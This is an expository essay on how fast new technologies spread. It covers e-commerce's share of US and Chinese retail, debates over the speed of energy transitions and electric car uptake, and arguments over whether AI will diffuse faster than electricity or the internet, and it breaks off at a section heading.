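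The measure covers retailers' sales of goods and services when the buyer orders or agrees the price online, even if payment happens elsewhere. A drill ordered online and collected from the shop therefore counts as an online sale. The Census Bureau's *Quarterly Retail E-Commerce Sales 1st Quarter 2026* (2026) excludes travel services, ticket agencies and financial brokers, which it does not class as retailers. It also excludes restaurants and, since April 2025, businesses without paid employees. Total retail sales, however, include cars and petrol, which people seldom order online. The official percentage is therefore lower than most people's sense of how much they buy online.

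E-commerce's share of US retail sales passed 1% in 2000, 2% in early 2004, 4% in 2009 and 8% in 2016, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis table *E-Commerce Retail Sales as a Percent of Total Sales* (FRED, 2026). The doublings took three and a half years, five and a half, and seven. But the annual gain rose from about 0.4 percentage points between 2002 and 2007 to 0.85 between 2013 and 2019. The faster growth came after smartphones had become common and while Amazon was building warehouses close to cities. This is consistent with the idea that a lack of smartphones and nearby warehouses had held back sales, but growth that follows an S-curve also speeds up at this stage without any new cause.

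Then the pandemic closed many shops. The online share jumped from 11.9% to 16.3% in a single quarter of 2020, slightly more than it had gained in the previous four years. Sellers could handle the jump because the payment systems, warehouses and delivery routes already existed. Once people could choose freely again, the share fell back to 14.2% by mid-2022, and it did not pass its 2020 peak until the third quarter of 2025.

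The online share rose by 0.92 points a year over the five years to the end of 2019. A straight line at that rate reaches about 17% in early 2026, and the published figure was 16.9%. Judged against that line, the pandemic brought purchases forward by a few years and had little lasting effect. But growth was speeding up before the pandemic, and the share rose by 1.3 points in 2019. If that faster growth would have continued without the pandemic, the share is now lower than it would have been.

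The online share of US retail sales rose by about a tenth of a percentage point between the second and third quarters of 2026, although the figures first published for those quarters differ by 0.8 points. The Census Bureau's *Quarterly Retail E-Commerce Sales* (2026) put the share at 17.1% in the second quarter. *Nearly 18% of US retail sales were online in the third quarter* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that the Bureau's release of 19 November put it at 17.9% in the third. Most of the difference arises because the Bureau revised its past estimates between the two releases. It now calculates that online sales grew by 1.6% between the two quarters and all retail sales by 1.1%, which implies a revised second-quarter share of about 17.8%.

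### Halfway to what?

These figures cannot show whether online shopping is near the end of its growth or still has most of it to come. The answer depends on the ceiling of the S-curve. Using the logistic formula with a ceiling of 100%, ln(f / (1 − f)) is −5.11 at a share of 0.6% and −1.52 at 17.9%. It rose by 3.59 in 26.75 years, or 0.134 a year. At the halfway mark it will be zero, so the remaining 1.52 will take another eleven years or so, until about 2038. Lower ceilings give very different answers from the same two figures:

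| Assumed ceiling | Halfway mark | Takeover time | Share the curve gives for late 2019 (actual: 11.2%) | Share in 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2021 | 25 years | 11.0% | 23% |
| 50% | 2031 | 31 years | 8.8% | 35% |
| 100% | 2038 | 33 years | 8.1% | 45% |

With the 25% ceiling, the fastest growth is already over. With the 100% ceiling, it is more than a decade away.

The curve with the lowest ceiling fits best so far. It comes close to the actual share for 2019 and implies a rise of 0.9 points over the past year, compared with 1.9 for the curve with the highest ceiling. The actual rise, based on the revised growth rates, was about 0.8 points. But all three curves give too low a share for 2009, when the actual share was 4.1%, so none fits the whole history well. The ceiling can also change. In 2000 Steckel named tailored clothing, fresh fruit and antique furniture as things that would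 be very difficult to sell online, and people now buy all three online. Forecasters who had set a ceiling by listing suitable products would have had to raise it several times.

### Faster in China

Online shopping started later in China than in the United States but grew much faster. By private estimates, it made up a little over 1% of Chinese retail sales in 2008. According to China's National Bureau of Statistics, online sales of physical goods were 10.8% of retail sales in 2015 and 24.9% in 2020. The rise from about 1% to about 11% took about seven years in China, compared with nineteen in the United States.

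Chinese companies could copy web technology that already worked, but they still had to win shoppers' trust and organise delivery. Few Chinese shoppers had credit cards when the online marketplace Taobao opened in 2003. Its owner, Alibaba, introduced a payment service, Alipay, that held the buyer's money until the goods arrived, so buyers did not have to trust unknown sellers. Couriers were cheap, cities were dense, and smartphones soon gave many people their first convenient access to the internet. Online shopping probably also spread faster because many smaller cities had few large modern shops. Chinese web shops often offered goods that nobody sold locally, while American ones had to draw customers away from nearby supermarkets and malls.

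Rapid growth did not continue. China's online share stayed close to 27% from 2022 to 2024. Britain's official share reached more than a third during the lockdowns of early 2021, then fell back to about 27%. These levels give some support to the view that the online share in the United States has a low ceiling. The comparison is rough because British retail figures leave out car dealers, which make up about a fifth of American retail sales, and Chinese figures include restaurant meals.

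The online share of sales varies as much between products as between countries. In 2005 Forrester, another research firm, expected online shops to take 48% of that year's sales of computer hardware and software, 26% of travel, 20% of books and 13% of consumer electronics. Buyers can judge these products from a description, and most are either valuable for their weight or need no delivery. Fresh food is heavy, cheap and perishable, and shoppers like to choose it themselves. A national average of 2% or 3% therefore combined trades that had already changed a great deal with others that had hardly changed.

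### What forecasters expected

Forrester published forecasts throughout the boom, so its record is a useful test of whether experts expected change too soon. The outcomes below include travel, as most of these forecasts did:

| Forecast | Year forecast | Online sales expected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forrester, 1997 | 2000 | $7 billion | $38–45 billion |
| Forrester, 1998 | 2003 | $108 billion | about $114 billion |
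| Forrester, 1999 | 2004 | $184 billion | $141 billion |
| Forrester, 2000 | 2005 | $269 billion | about $172 billion |
| eMarketer, 2001 | 2004 | $126 billion | about $128 billion |

The outcomes for 2003 to 2005 come from Forrester's later surveys, and the 2005 figure is an estimate made during that year. For eMarketer, the outcome is the Census figure plus Forrester's travel figure, because eMarketer calculated its own totals that way. The 1998 forecast left out cars, so its accuracy is partly luck.

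Forecasts were far too low before the stock market boom and far too high at its height, while eMarketer's forecast after the crash was nearly right. Executives and officials shared the optimism of the boom. *500 Percent E-Commerce Growth Predicted* (Internet News, 1999) reported a survey of 150 of them, in which 72% expected online retail sales of more than $50 billion in 2001. The Census Bureau's first estimate for that year was $33 billion.

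Forrester's reasoning shows where the optimism went wrong. Forrester's *Online Retail To Reach $184 Billion By 2004* forecast that the number of households shopping online would rise from 17 million to 49 million, and that the average household's online spending would rise from $1,167 to $3,738 a year. The forecast therefore depended as much on each household spending more as on more households shopping online. The report predicted that much of the extra spending would go on everyday purchases such as groceries, which required local warehouses and vans that Webvan soon proved unable to pay for.

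Forecasts of the online share look far worse than forecasts in dollars. A year later, Forrester expected online sales to reach 11% of all retail sales by 2005, according to the trade magazine TWICE. By the Census Bureau's measure, the share was 2.5% in 2005 and did not reach 11% until late 2019, fourteen years after the forecast date. But part of this gap comes from differing definitions. For 2004, Forrester counted $89 billion of online sales excluding travel, or 4.6% of its retail total. The Census Bureau's *E-commerce 2005* reported $76 billion, which was 2.2% of its much larger retail total.

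The same problem can make a cautious forecast look far too high. In the mid-2000s Forrester predicted that the online share would rise from nearly 7% in 2004 to 12% in 2010, or about 1.7-fold. On the Census measure, the share more than doubled over those years but was still under 5% in 2010.

At the height of the boom, Steckel made a more cautious forecast, using a model in which people buy online only after they have a computer and internet access. Both were spreading more slowly by then. ClickZ's *Consumer E-Commerce Growth Expectations May Be Unrealistic* reports the forecast as growth of 50% in 2000, 30% for the next year or two, and 20% for a year or two after that. The figure for 2000 was much too low, since online retail sales rose by 92%. But two years at 30% and two at 20% give 2.4-fold growth from 2000 to 2004, close to the 2.6-fold growth the Census Bureau counted. The comparison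 is inexact because Steckel was forecasting the number of buyers, not their spending. Still, a model based on what people needed before they could buy online did better than the research firms' unpublished methods. Steckel also noted that these firms sold advice to internet companies, which gave them a reason to publish large numbers.

In 2000 Forrester forecast that online trade between US firms would reach $2.7 trillion by 2004, with more than half passing through new web marketplaces where many buyers and sellers could meet. The Census Bureau counted $1.9 trillion, including trade through electronic data interchange (EDI), in which firms' computers exchange orders and invoices in a standard format. In 2005 wholesalers still made more than four-fifths of their electronic sales through EDI. Firms that already had working connections to their suppliers had little reason to replace them.

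### Large effects from a small share

One reply is that the online share was always the wrong thing to watch, because e-commerce changed shops and companies well before it took much of their trade. William Daley, the US commerce secretary, made this point on the day the first official figure came out, arguing that e-commerce's effect on what consumers knew about products and prices went "far beyond today's percentage", according to Supermarket News.

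Retailers told Forrester that the web influenced 20% of their in-store sales in 2004, about nine times the online share of retail sales measured by the Census Bureau. The figure is uncertain, because a customer who checked a price online might have bought the same thing anyway, and retailers could not reliably tell. But shops did have to respond to customers who could compare prices at home.

A small loss of sales can also badly damage a shop with high fixed costs. A bookshop that sells $100 of books for every $70 it pays publishers, and spends $27 on rent and staff, makes a profit of $3. If a tenth of its sales move online and its rent and staff costs stay the same, its margin over what it pays publishers falls from $30 to $27, which leaves no profit. The American bookshop chain Borders closed in 2011, when less than 5% of retail sales were online. The online share of book sales was far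 higher, and Borders had worsened its position by taking on debt and letting Amazon run its website for years.

The reply is therefore right about particular trades. Travel agencies and booking services already took 24% of their revenue online in 2000, compared with 0.9% for retailers. But this does not show that the forecasts made during the boom, which were about sales, were correct, or that shopping as a whole had changed by then. Supermarkets had little online competition for another decade or more. In 2000 a forecaster could have predicted both outcomes fairly well from each trade's online share, profit margins and delivery costs.

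## Whether deliberate effort can shorten a transition

Nobody directed the growth of online shopping in the United States. Separate companies added payment systems, warehouses and delivery routes as each became worth building, so part of the delay may have come from a lack of coordination. Governments often try to direct changes in energy supply because they want to import less oil, clean the air or limit climate change. If energy systems change slowly even when governments push hard, forecasters can rely on long lags, but if determined governments have changed them quickly, past lags may partly reflect weak effort.

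Energy researchers argued about whether deliberate effort can shorten a transition in the journal *Energy Research & Social Science* in 2016. The exchange began with *How long will it take?*, in which Benjamin Sovacool, a professor of energy policy, set newer evidence against the mainstream view that energy transitions take decades or even centuries.

### Ten fast cases

The geographer Vaclav Smil is the best-known defender of the view that transitions are slow. By his figures, coal reached a quarter of the world's energy supply in 1871, more than 500 years after the first commercial coal mines opened in England. Oil reached a quarter in 1953, more than 90 years after the first commercial well in Pennsylvania.

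In *Energy Transitions*, Smil (2020) expects the shift away from fossil fuels to be slow, like earlier transitions, mainly because of its scale. Smil reports that the fossil fuels produced worldwide in 2018 contained about 9.2 billion tonnes of carbon. Making cement, steel, plastics and ammonia took at least 15% of the world's primary energy, and nobody could yet make them without fossil carbon at an acceptable price. Smil called it "utterly unrealistic and irresponsible" to suggest that the world could give up fossil carbon in two or three decades. But Smil accepted that commitment "can make a real difference to its rate of progress", so the disagreement is about how much difference it can make.

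Sovacool (2016), in *The history and politics of energy transitions*, describes ten changes that went much faster. The last column gives the years each one needed to go from 1% to 25% of its market, or from 25% to zero in Ontario:

| Place and technology | Change in share | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden: efficient controls for fluorescent lights | about 10% of the market in 1996, almost 70% in 2000 | 7 |
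| China: improved cookstoves | under 1% of the market in 1982, over 80% in 1998 | 8 |
| Indonesia: gas cookstoves | 3 million stoves in 2007, 43 million in 2009 (two-thirds of households) | 3 |
| Brazil: cars that run on any mix of petrol and ethanol | 17% of new cars in 2004, 90% in 2009 | 1 |
| United States: air conditioning | 12% of people in 1960, 36% in 1970 | 16 |
| Kuwait: oil | negligible in 1946, over 90% of energy in 1950 | 2 |
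| Netherlands: natural gas | under 2% of energy in 1959, 50% in 1971 | 10 |
| France: nuclear power | 4% of electricity in 1970, almost 40% in 1982 | 11 |
| Denmark: power stations that also supply heat | trivial in 1970, 61% of electricity in 2010 | 3 |
| Ontario: closing coal plants | 25% of electricity in 2003, zero in 2014 | 11 |

Sovacool counts almost a billion people affected by these changes, but the Chinese and Indonesian stove programmes account for more than four-fifths of them. The Danish case is the least convincing because its fastest change, from 90% oil-based electricity in 1976 to 95% coal-based electricity in 1981, replaced one fossil fuel with another.

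### Objections to the fast cases

Grubler, Wilson and Nemet (2016) replied in *Apples, oranges, and consistent comparisons of the temporal dynamics of energy transitions* that Sovacool had compared unlike things. (Grubler is the Arnulf Grübler who measured takeover times for canals, railways and cars.) They said Sovacool had halved the times by measuring transitions only up to 25% of the market, whereas the historical studies measured them up to 50%.

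The logistic formula gives a smaller correction. With a ceiling of 100%, climbing from 1% to 25% takes (ln 99 − ln 3)/r, or 3.5/r years, and reaching 50% takes ln(99)/r, or 4.6/r years. Stopping at 25% therefore shortens the time by about a quarter. Grubler and colleagues doubled Sovacool's figures and left out Brazil and Kuwait, but still got a range of only 6 to 32 years. Twentieth-century transitions in western Europe took 47 to 69 years, so most of the gap must have another cause.

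Counting sales instead of equipment in use causes a larger error. Cars that could run on ethanol made up 90% of Brazil's new cars in 2009 but 40% of its registered cars in 2010, and ethanol supplied 18% of the energy used on its roads. American carmakers put catalytic converters in all their new cars within a year, long before most cars on the road had one.

Most of the ten places also adopted something that others had already developed. France, for example, built its reactors under licence to an American design. A country that adopts later can skip most of a technology's slow early development. Grubler and colleagues cite a sample of 16 energy technologies that took 22 years on average to get from their first commercial sales to 2.5% of potential users. In 13 energy technologies, growth took longest in the region where the technology began and least time in the regions that adopted it last.

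These objections can help a forecaster choose a reference class. Sovacool's cases are a reasonable guide to how quickly Belgium might adopt a proven heating system, but a poor guide to how quickly the world will adopt a technology that engineers are still trying to make work.

Sovacool accepted that speed depends heavily on the choice of dates. Brazil's ethanol-capable cars took about one year to become common if we count from the start of the national programme, and more than eighty if from the first Brazilian engine that could burn ethanol. Sovacool and Geels (2016) replied to the critics in *Further reflections on the temporality of energy transitions*, and urged researchers to consider the speed of different parts of an energy system at different scales.

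One part of an energy system can grow quickly while the system as a whole hardly changes. American hydroelectric capacity tripled between 1949 and 1964, but its share of electricity fell from 32% to 16% because demand and other sources grew faster. The Fraser Institute's *Halfway Between Kyoto and 2050* reports that fossil fuels' share of the world's energy fell only from nearly 86% in 1997 to about 82% in 2022, while the amount burned kept rising.

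### What makes diffusion slow

Grübler had identified several causes of slow diffusion twenty years before this exchange. A technology takes longer to spread when it belongs to a larger system, needs new infrastructure, or must replace long-lived things such as buildings and power stations. It also arrives later in places far from its origin. Britain introduced the postage stamp in 1840, and 37 other countries took almost fifty years to copy it, although a stamp needs little more than paper and a post office.

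Places that adopt a technology late usually adopt it quickly but end up using it less than places that started early. Americans began buying cars in large numbers around 1910 and by the mid-1990s had almost 600 per thousand people. Britain, which started around 1930, had about 400, and Japan, which started in the 1950s, had about 300. Grübler attributes the difference to the decades Americans had spent building suburbs and habits around the car.

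If weak effort were the main cause of delay, a government that owned the railways and factories should have finished much sooner than private companies did. Grubler and colleagues compare takeover times in the United States and the Soviet Union:

| Change | United States (years) | Russia and the Soviet Union (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing steam locomotives | 12 | 13 |
| Improving existing railway track | 26 | 27 |
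| Building the railway network | 54 | 37 before 1930, 44 afterwards |
| Building all transport networks | 80 | 80 |

In both the United States and the Soviet Union, engineers replaced locomotives on existing track several times faster than they built the network. Central planning seems to have made little difference, even though Soviet planners could copy foreign technology. But takeover time, which measures how long a network took to approach its final size, is a weak measure of effort. A government that keeps extending its railways will have a long takeover time however hard it works. The track improvements also differed, since Americans treated wooden sleepers with preservative while the Soviets electrified lines.

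Large systems can change quickly without a government push if users gain enough. Within 25 years, electric lamps took over 80% of American lighting from gas and kerosene. Earlier changes in British lighting had taken 75 to 126 years. Electric light was cleaner and more convenient, and soon much cheaper.

### Atomic bombs and nuclear power

Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split the uranium atom in Berlin in December 1938, and Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out what had happened within weeks. The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945, less than seven years later. From 1942, the US Army ran the bomb programme, the Manhattan Project, which spent about $2 billion and employed more than 100,000 people at its peak. Nobody knew which method of making the explosive material would work, so the Army built plants for several methods at once. This wasted money but saved the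 years engineers would have spent trying the methods one after another.

The Manhattan Project had a single customer, which wanted a few bombs and would pay almost any price for them. Nuclear power used the same discovery and also had strong government support, but dozens of utilities had to order plants, find sites and recover their costs from customers. It did not supply 20% of American electricity until 1995.

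War shortened the early stage of other technologies too. Nuclear power, jet aircraft and an oil-refining process called fluid catalytic cracking all developed unusually quickly. Grubler and colleagues link this to military buyers who cared little about price and to companies that shared their patents. Some researchers have therefore proposed wartime mobilisation as a model for climate policy. *Critiquing the use of war to mobilise peaceful climate action* (2018) defends the idea as a way to organise finance, labour and institutions, while accepting that it has limits. The model suits developing a new reactor or a better battery more than replacing the heating in millions of homes, because each home needs its own installer and the owner's agreement.

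### Electric cars in Norway and China

Electric cars are a harder test because millions of people have to choose them. Norway exempted them from its purchase tax in 1990, then from road tolls in 1997 and value-added tax in 2001, and later let them use bus lanes. In 2010, twenty years after the first exemption, Norwegians still owned only a few thousand electric cars, most of them tiny and with a short range. Then foreign carmakers began to sell ordinary family cars with modern batteries. The electric share of new cars rose from under 2% in 2011 to 13% in 2014, 54% in 2020 and 96% in 2025.

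The tax exemptions made a large difference once there were electric cars worth buying. Around 2020, taxes raised the price of a petrol Volkswagen Golf in Norway from about €22,000 to €34,000, while the electric version cost about €33,000 with almost no tax. The state also helped pay for fast chargers along the main roads, and most owners could charge at home. Neighbouring countries had the same cars on sale but weaker incentives. In 2024, electric cars made up 89% of new cars in Norway, 51% in Denmark, 35% in Sweden and 14% in the European Union.

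Norway is small and rich and has no large carmaker to protect, so critics of Sovacool's cases could object to it too. None of this is true of China, whose government began to subsidise electric vehicles in 2009 and later exempted buyers from purchase tax. Shanghai gave electric cars free licence plates when a plate for a petrol car cost about 90,000 yuan at auction. Cities and state-owned companies built public chargers, and from 2019 carmakers had to produce enough electric cars or buy credits from rivals that did. Chinese companies built the world's largest battery industry. Electric cars, including plug-in hybrids, rose from about 1% of new passenger cars in 2015 to 6% in 2020 and slightly more than half in 2025.

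Electric cars went from 1% to 25% of new car sales in about seven years in both Norway and China, which would put them among the faster of Sovacool's cases. Their share of all cars on the road rises more slowly. Norway had about 2.8 million cars in 2024, and Norwegians buy roughly 150,000 new ones a year, so new cars replace just over 5% of the fleet annually. Electric cars were about 27% of the fleet in the autumn of 2024. Even if every new car is electric and replaces a petrol or diesel car, electric cars cannot reach 90% of the fleet before the mid-2030s. In China, they were about 12% of all vehicles at the end of 2025.

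Electric cars have spread faster than Grübler expected in 1996. He calculated that Americans would scrap 99% of their cars within two or three decades and could in principle replace them all with zero-emission vehicles. But he expected the fuel supply to take longer to build, so the most important clean technologies would probably not become widespread until after 2050. His reasoning has held up well for hydrogen cars, which need a new fuel network and are still rare. Battery cars avoided much of the delay because they could use the existing electricity grid. By the middle of 2025, about one in four new cars sold worldwide was electric, according to the consultancy McKinsey.

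### Conditions for a fast transition

In the fast cases, the product already worked, and users gained something they valued or paid little for it. The networks it needed already existed or grew at the same time. Often a single organisation could make the main decisions. Indonesia, for instance, gave households a stove and their first cylinder of gas, cut the kerosene subsidy and built gas terminals to supply the cylinders. In France, one state-owned utility built a standard reactor many times.

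Governments also helped the people and companies that stood to lose. *Historical energy transitions* (Fouquet, 2016) identifies the reaction of declining industries as a crucial source of delay. When the Netherlands decided in 1965 to close its coal mines, which supported about 75,000 jobs, the government retrained miners, subsidised new industries in the region and gave the state mining company a stake in the new gas field.

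Subsidizing a purchase may speed adoption more than an equal improvement in later returns. In Edwin Mansfield's study of twelve industrial innovations, doubling the initial investment slowed adoption unless profitability rose 2.3-fold. Households may behave differently from the steel companies and breweries he studied, but free stoves and untaxed cars also lower the upfront price.

Government effort is neither necessary nor sufficient for a fast transition. Kuwait's switch to oil and the spread of air conditioning in America happened almost entirely through the market. India launched a national programme for improved cookstoves in the early 1980s, at about the same time as China. It paid at least half the cost of most stoves and distributed around 35 million by 2002. But many cracked, smoked or did not suit the way families cooked, and people went back to their old stoves. In China, by contrast,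 villagers built and maintained the new stoves themselves and paid most of the cost.

The Indian stove programme had money and official support, and it needed no new infrastructure. But it lacked a product that users preferred, and this alone was enough to make it fail. Officials could have discovered the problem early by returning to the first villages after a year to see which stoves people were using.

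India later tried again with bottled gas. From 2016 the government gave poor households free gas connections, and official coverage rose from about 62% of households to nearly all of them by 2021. This was one of the fastest energy transitions on record if measured by connections, but what people cooked with changed much more slowly. India's National Family Health Survey of 2019–21 found that only 59% of households cooked mainly with clean fuel, up from 44% four or five years earlier. The government had removed the initial cost, but many families could not afford to keep refilling the cylinder.

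### What to infer from political will

In *The pace of governed energy transitions*, Kern and Rogge (2016) thought earlier transitions were only a partial guide to the future because nobody had consciously governed them. They wrote that many governments and organisations were now trying to speed up the move away from fossil fuels, and that the 2015 Paris climate agreement signalled the necessary political will. Grubler and colleagues called political will "a poor aggregate substitute" for understanding what drives the speed of transitions.

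The claim that deliberate effort shortens transitions can also be circular. If we call a government determined because its programme succeeded, we cannot explain the success by its determination. To test the claim fairly, researchers have to identify the effort before looking at the results, and include programmes that failed.

Suzuki (2024), in *Political Acceleration in Energy Transitions*, found that in the European Union and the G7, low-carbon electricity had not grown faster, and fossil fuels had not declined faster, under the climate policies since 1990 than in earlier decades. Changes in electricity demand were the main influence. This counts against Kern and Rogge's optimism, but it does not show that deliberate effort is useless, because governments also made such efforts in the earlier decades, when they planned and paid for the nuclear programmes of the 1970s and 1980s.

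Judging an effort too early can also mislead. Smil pointed out that Germany had been promoting renewable energy since 2000 but still got 37% of its electricity from coal in 2018. Since 2010 it had cut its carbon dioxide emissions by 7%, no more than the United States, which had mostly just switched from coal to cheaper gas. By 2024 coal's share of Germany's electricity had dropped to about 22%, even though it had closed its last nuclear plants the year before.

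Forecasters usually need to discount official targets, even when the government is serious about them. Ontario promised in 2003 to close its coal plants by 2007 but finished in 2014. France planned 80 nuclear plants by 1985 and 170 by 2000, but built 56 reactors between 1974 and 1989. Both programmes still transformed the electricity supply. In 2017 Norway set a target of selling only zero-emission new cars by 2025. It came closer to its target than Ontario or France, but a fifth of its new cars were already electric when it set the target.

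International promises are weaker evidence. Warwick Business School's *Green day* reports that most signatories of the Paris agreement have not delivered on their earlier pledges, and the United States has withdrawn. Forecasters should give more weight to money a government has already spent, contracts it has signed and penalties it enforces. They should also ask which cause of delay the effort would remove. Money can speed up engineering, lower the price and build chargers, but it won't shorten the life of existing cars and boilers unless the government pays people to scrap them.

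Long programmes also have to survive changes of government. Suppose a transition needs twelve years of support, with an election every four years and an 80% chance that the support survives each one. The chance that it survives all three is 0.8^3, or about 51%. In 2025 the US Congress ended the federal tax credit for electric cars. Their share of new sales fell from about 10% in the third quarter to about 6% in the fourth, partly because buyers had rushed to claim the credit before it expired.

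Support matters less once the product can compete without it. China stopped paying direct subsidies to buyers of electric cars at the end of 2022, although it kept a tax exemption for buyers and later paid people to trade in old cars. The electric share of new cars still rose from 28% in 2022 to nearly half in 2024. By then, Chinese buyers could choose from many cheap electric models, and large manufacturers depended on selling them.

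## Whether AI can avoid the earlier delays

Forecasts of when AI will transform society range from the next few years to the next century, and much of the disagreement is about how much delay to expect. Some researchers expect AI to pass through the same slow stages as electricity, however capable it becomes. Others think it can shorten or skip those stages because it runs on devices people already own, can do some of the work of integrating itself into organisations, and can help its developers build better AI before most firms have learned to use the current version.

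### Speed limits at every stage

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor of Princeton University made the best-known argument that AI will face similar delays. They compared AI with electricity and the internet and expected it to transform the economy, but "on the timescale of decades". They also argued that people can and should keep AI under control as a tool, so the essay is partly a forecast and partly advice.

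Their stages are close to Schumpeter's, except that they split his last stage into adoption and diffusion. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the wider change in organisations, laws and habits that supports its use. They see a speed limit at each stage.

In their view, invention is slower than it looks because the tests AI developers use exaggerate progress. The language model GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10% on the American bar exam, which rewards knowledge of the law more than the skills of a working lawyer. Products take time because they have to work in places their developers do not control. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay, illustrates this with two systems. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better at chess than any human after three hours of playing against itself, since the rules of chess determine who has won. Self-driving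 cars took more than two decades because developers had to try each version on real roads and learn from what went wrong.

Adoption can go badly even when a product has passed its maker's tests. The health-software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal checks, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Diffusion also often requires many parties to agree. Narayanan and Kapoor note in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that air traffic control still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of keeping it have become obvious.

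In the guide they reduced their argument to a "long causal chain between AI capability increases and societal impact", and acknowledged that many readers find this almost tautological. Few people who disagree with them would deny that the chain exists. But a chain with many links can still be quick, so the forecast of decades also depends on the claim that each link will take about as long as it did for earlier technologies.

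One forecaster's record gives them some support. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who now expects AI to surpass human experts within a few years, predicted what the years up to 2026 would look like. Narayanan and Kapoor call his technical predictions "eerily accurate" but say that his predictions about society mostly pointed in the wrong direction, and Kokotajlo has conceded the latter. Brown and Duguid would have expected the social predictions to fare worse. But getting the direction of social change wrong does not show that social change is slow.

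In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, the most recent statement of the case, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) are more open to rapid technical progress. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and plan to study whether it can automate its own development, but they still think "the speed of human and organizational change" will limit how fast society changes.

### How much a bottleneck limits

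In medicine, for example, AI may speed up the discovery of drugs, but companies still have to test each drug on patients, which takes years.

When the steps of a process follow one another, the slow ones limit the whole. If a share s of the total time disappears and the rest stays the same, the process takes 1 − s of its old time. The speed-up is therefore at most

1 / (1 − s)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, because it also limits how much a program gains from extra processors. Suppose that a new drug takes ten years, three for discovery and seven for trials:

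| Change | Discovery (years) | Trials (years) | Total (years) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 7 | 10 | 1.0 |
| Discovery becomes ten times faster | 0.3 | 7 | 7.3 | 1.4 |
| Discovery becomes instant | 0 | 7 | 7 | 1.4 |
| Trials become twice as fast | 3 | 3.5 | 6.5 | 1.5 |
| Discovery becomes instant and trials twice as fast | 0 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 2.9 |

Once discovery is ten times faster, speeding it up further saves less than four months. Halving the length of trials saves more time than making discovery instant. Making the whole programme ten times faster would require cutting 90% of the original time, which no improvement in discovery could achieve.

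The formula limits how soon a drug can reach patients, but not how many drugs can reach them at once. If AI finds ten times as many good candidates and hospitals can test them all at the same time, ten times as many drugs will arrive after the same seven years. Better candidates would also help, since roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never win approval. If AI raised the success rate from one in ten to five in ten, the same number of trials would produce five times as many drugs.

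This distinction matters for one of the most quoted predictions about AI. In the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, suggested that AI could bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years. If each advance had to build on the last one's results in patients, seven-year trials would leave time for only one full round in a decade. But if most advances are independent, companies could test thousands of them at the same time.

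Kapoor and colleagues unfairly cite Amodei's prediction as an example of a view that often ignores bottlenecks. His essay discusses slow experiments, the complexity of the body and legal constraints at some length. He expected these to hold AI back at first, and AI to find ways round many of them later. Their disagreement with him is really about how many of the slow steps people can change.

### Trials, permits and trust

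Part of a drug trial is unavoidable waiting. To find out whether a treatment prevents deaths over five years, researchers have to follow patients for five years, unless an earlier sign reliably predicts the outcome. The rest of the time goes on recruiting patients, getting permission, analysing results and waiting for each stage to finish before starting the next. If three of the seven years of trials were unavoidable and four were procedure, making discovery and procedure instant would cut the ten-year programme to three years, a speed-up of about 3.3 times.

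The first Covid-19 vaccines show how much procedural delays can be shortened. In 2020, companies took about eleven months to get from the virus's genetic sequence to emergency authorisation. They overlapped the stages of their trials, governments paid for factories before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, and regulators examined the data as it came in. But the trials also produced an answer within months because the disease was spreading so fast. Trials of a drug to slow Alzheimer's disease would take longer because the disease progresses slowly.

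In their original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor described "hard limits" on how fast AI can learn from experiments on people, because of the experiments' social cost. They added that societies probably will not, and should not, let AI developers expand such experiments quickly. Such limits depend on what people are willing to permit. By November 2026 Kapoor and colleagues were asking how regulators could test drugs faster, for instance on computer models instead of patients. Both sides therefore accept that some of the rules can change, but they differ over how soon.

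Changing the rules may itself be slow. Before accepting a computer model in place of real trials, for example, a regulator will want evidence that the model predicts their results, and collecting that evidence requires real trials. The first replacement could take a decade and later ones much less. Trust can also lag behind evidence. Kapoor and colleagues mention the resistance to self-driving cars, which persists even though the cars are safer than human drivers.

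Researchers could settle much of this by using regulators' records to measure how long drugs that AI helps discover take to get from the first human test to approval. If that time halves within a few years for ordinary diseases, most of the delay was procedural. If it stays about the same while discovery speeds up, Narayanan and Kapoor were right about medicine, although software or accounting could still change much faster.

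### Less to install and less to redesign

AI has already avoided one delay that slowed electricity and the internet. In the 1990s an American household that wanted to go online usually had to buy a computer first, and many people waited years for prices to fall. A new AI model can reach hundreds of millions of people on the day it is released. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this, but think it made diffusion only slightly faster, because people still have to learn what the model is good for and change how they work. They suggest that adoption feels rapid because people now have to decide whether to use each new feature as soon as they hear of it, even if they usually decide not to.

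AI would save more time if it took over some of the complementary changes, such as rewriting a firm's old software and training its staff. *Lab vs. Life* attributes a version of this argument to people who expect rapid change. They think AI may adapt to existing jobs, whereas employers had to reorganise jobs around earlier technologies.

In 2025 people were still doing much of this work. OpenAI sent engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere to fit its models into their products. Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that employees often know how things are done in their firm without having written it down, so a model cannot learn it by reading. New employees learn it by asking colleagues and making mistakes. Whether AI can learn on the job as well as people do therefore matters as much to the speed of diffusion as its performance on tests does.

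AI cannot do all the complementary work from inside one firm, either. In a 2025 interview, *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, the researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu compared AI with the Industrial Revolution, which required more horsepower but also changes in farming, transport, law and finance, and the movement of people into cities. They expected very capable AI to be one of many parts of a similar transition.

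Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that, in offices, earlier software has already sped up many of the steps that AI now speeds up further, while regulation and other outside constraints hold back the rest. If a step takes 5% of the time needed to approve a building, making it instant saves only that 5%. A researcher could test this argument by timing whole processes, from application to permit or from claim to payment, before and after an office adopts AI. Surveys that ask workers how many hours they save on a task cannot show whether the whole process finishes sooner.

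### Whether competition forces adoption

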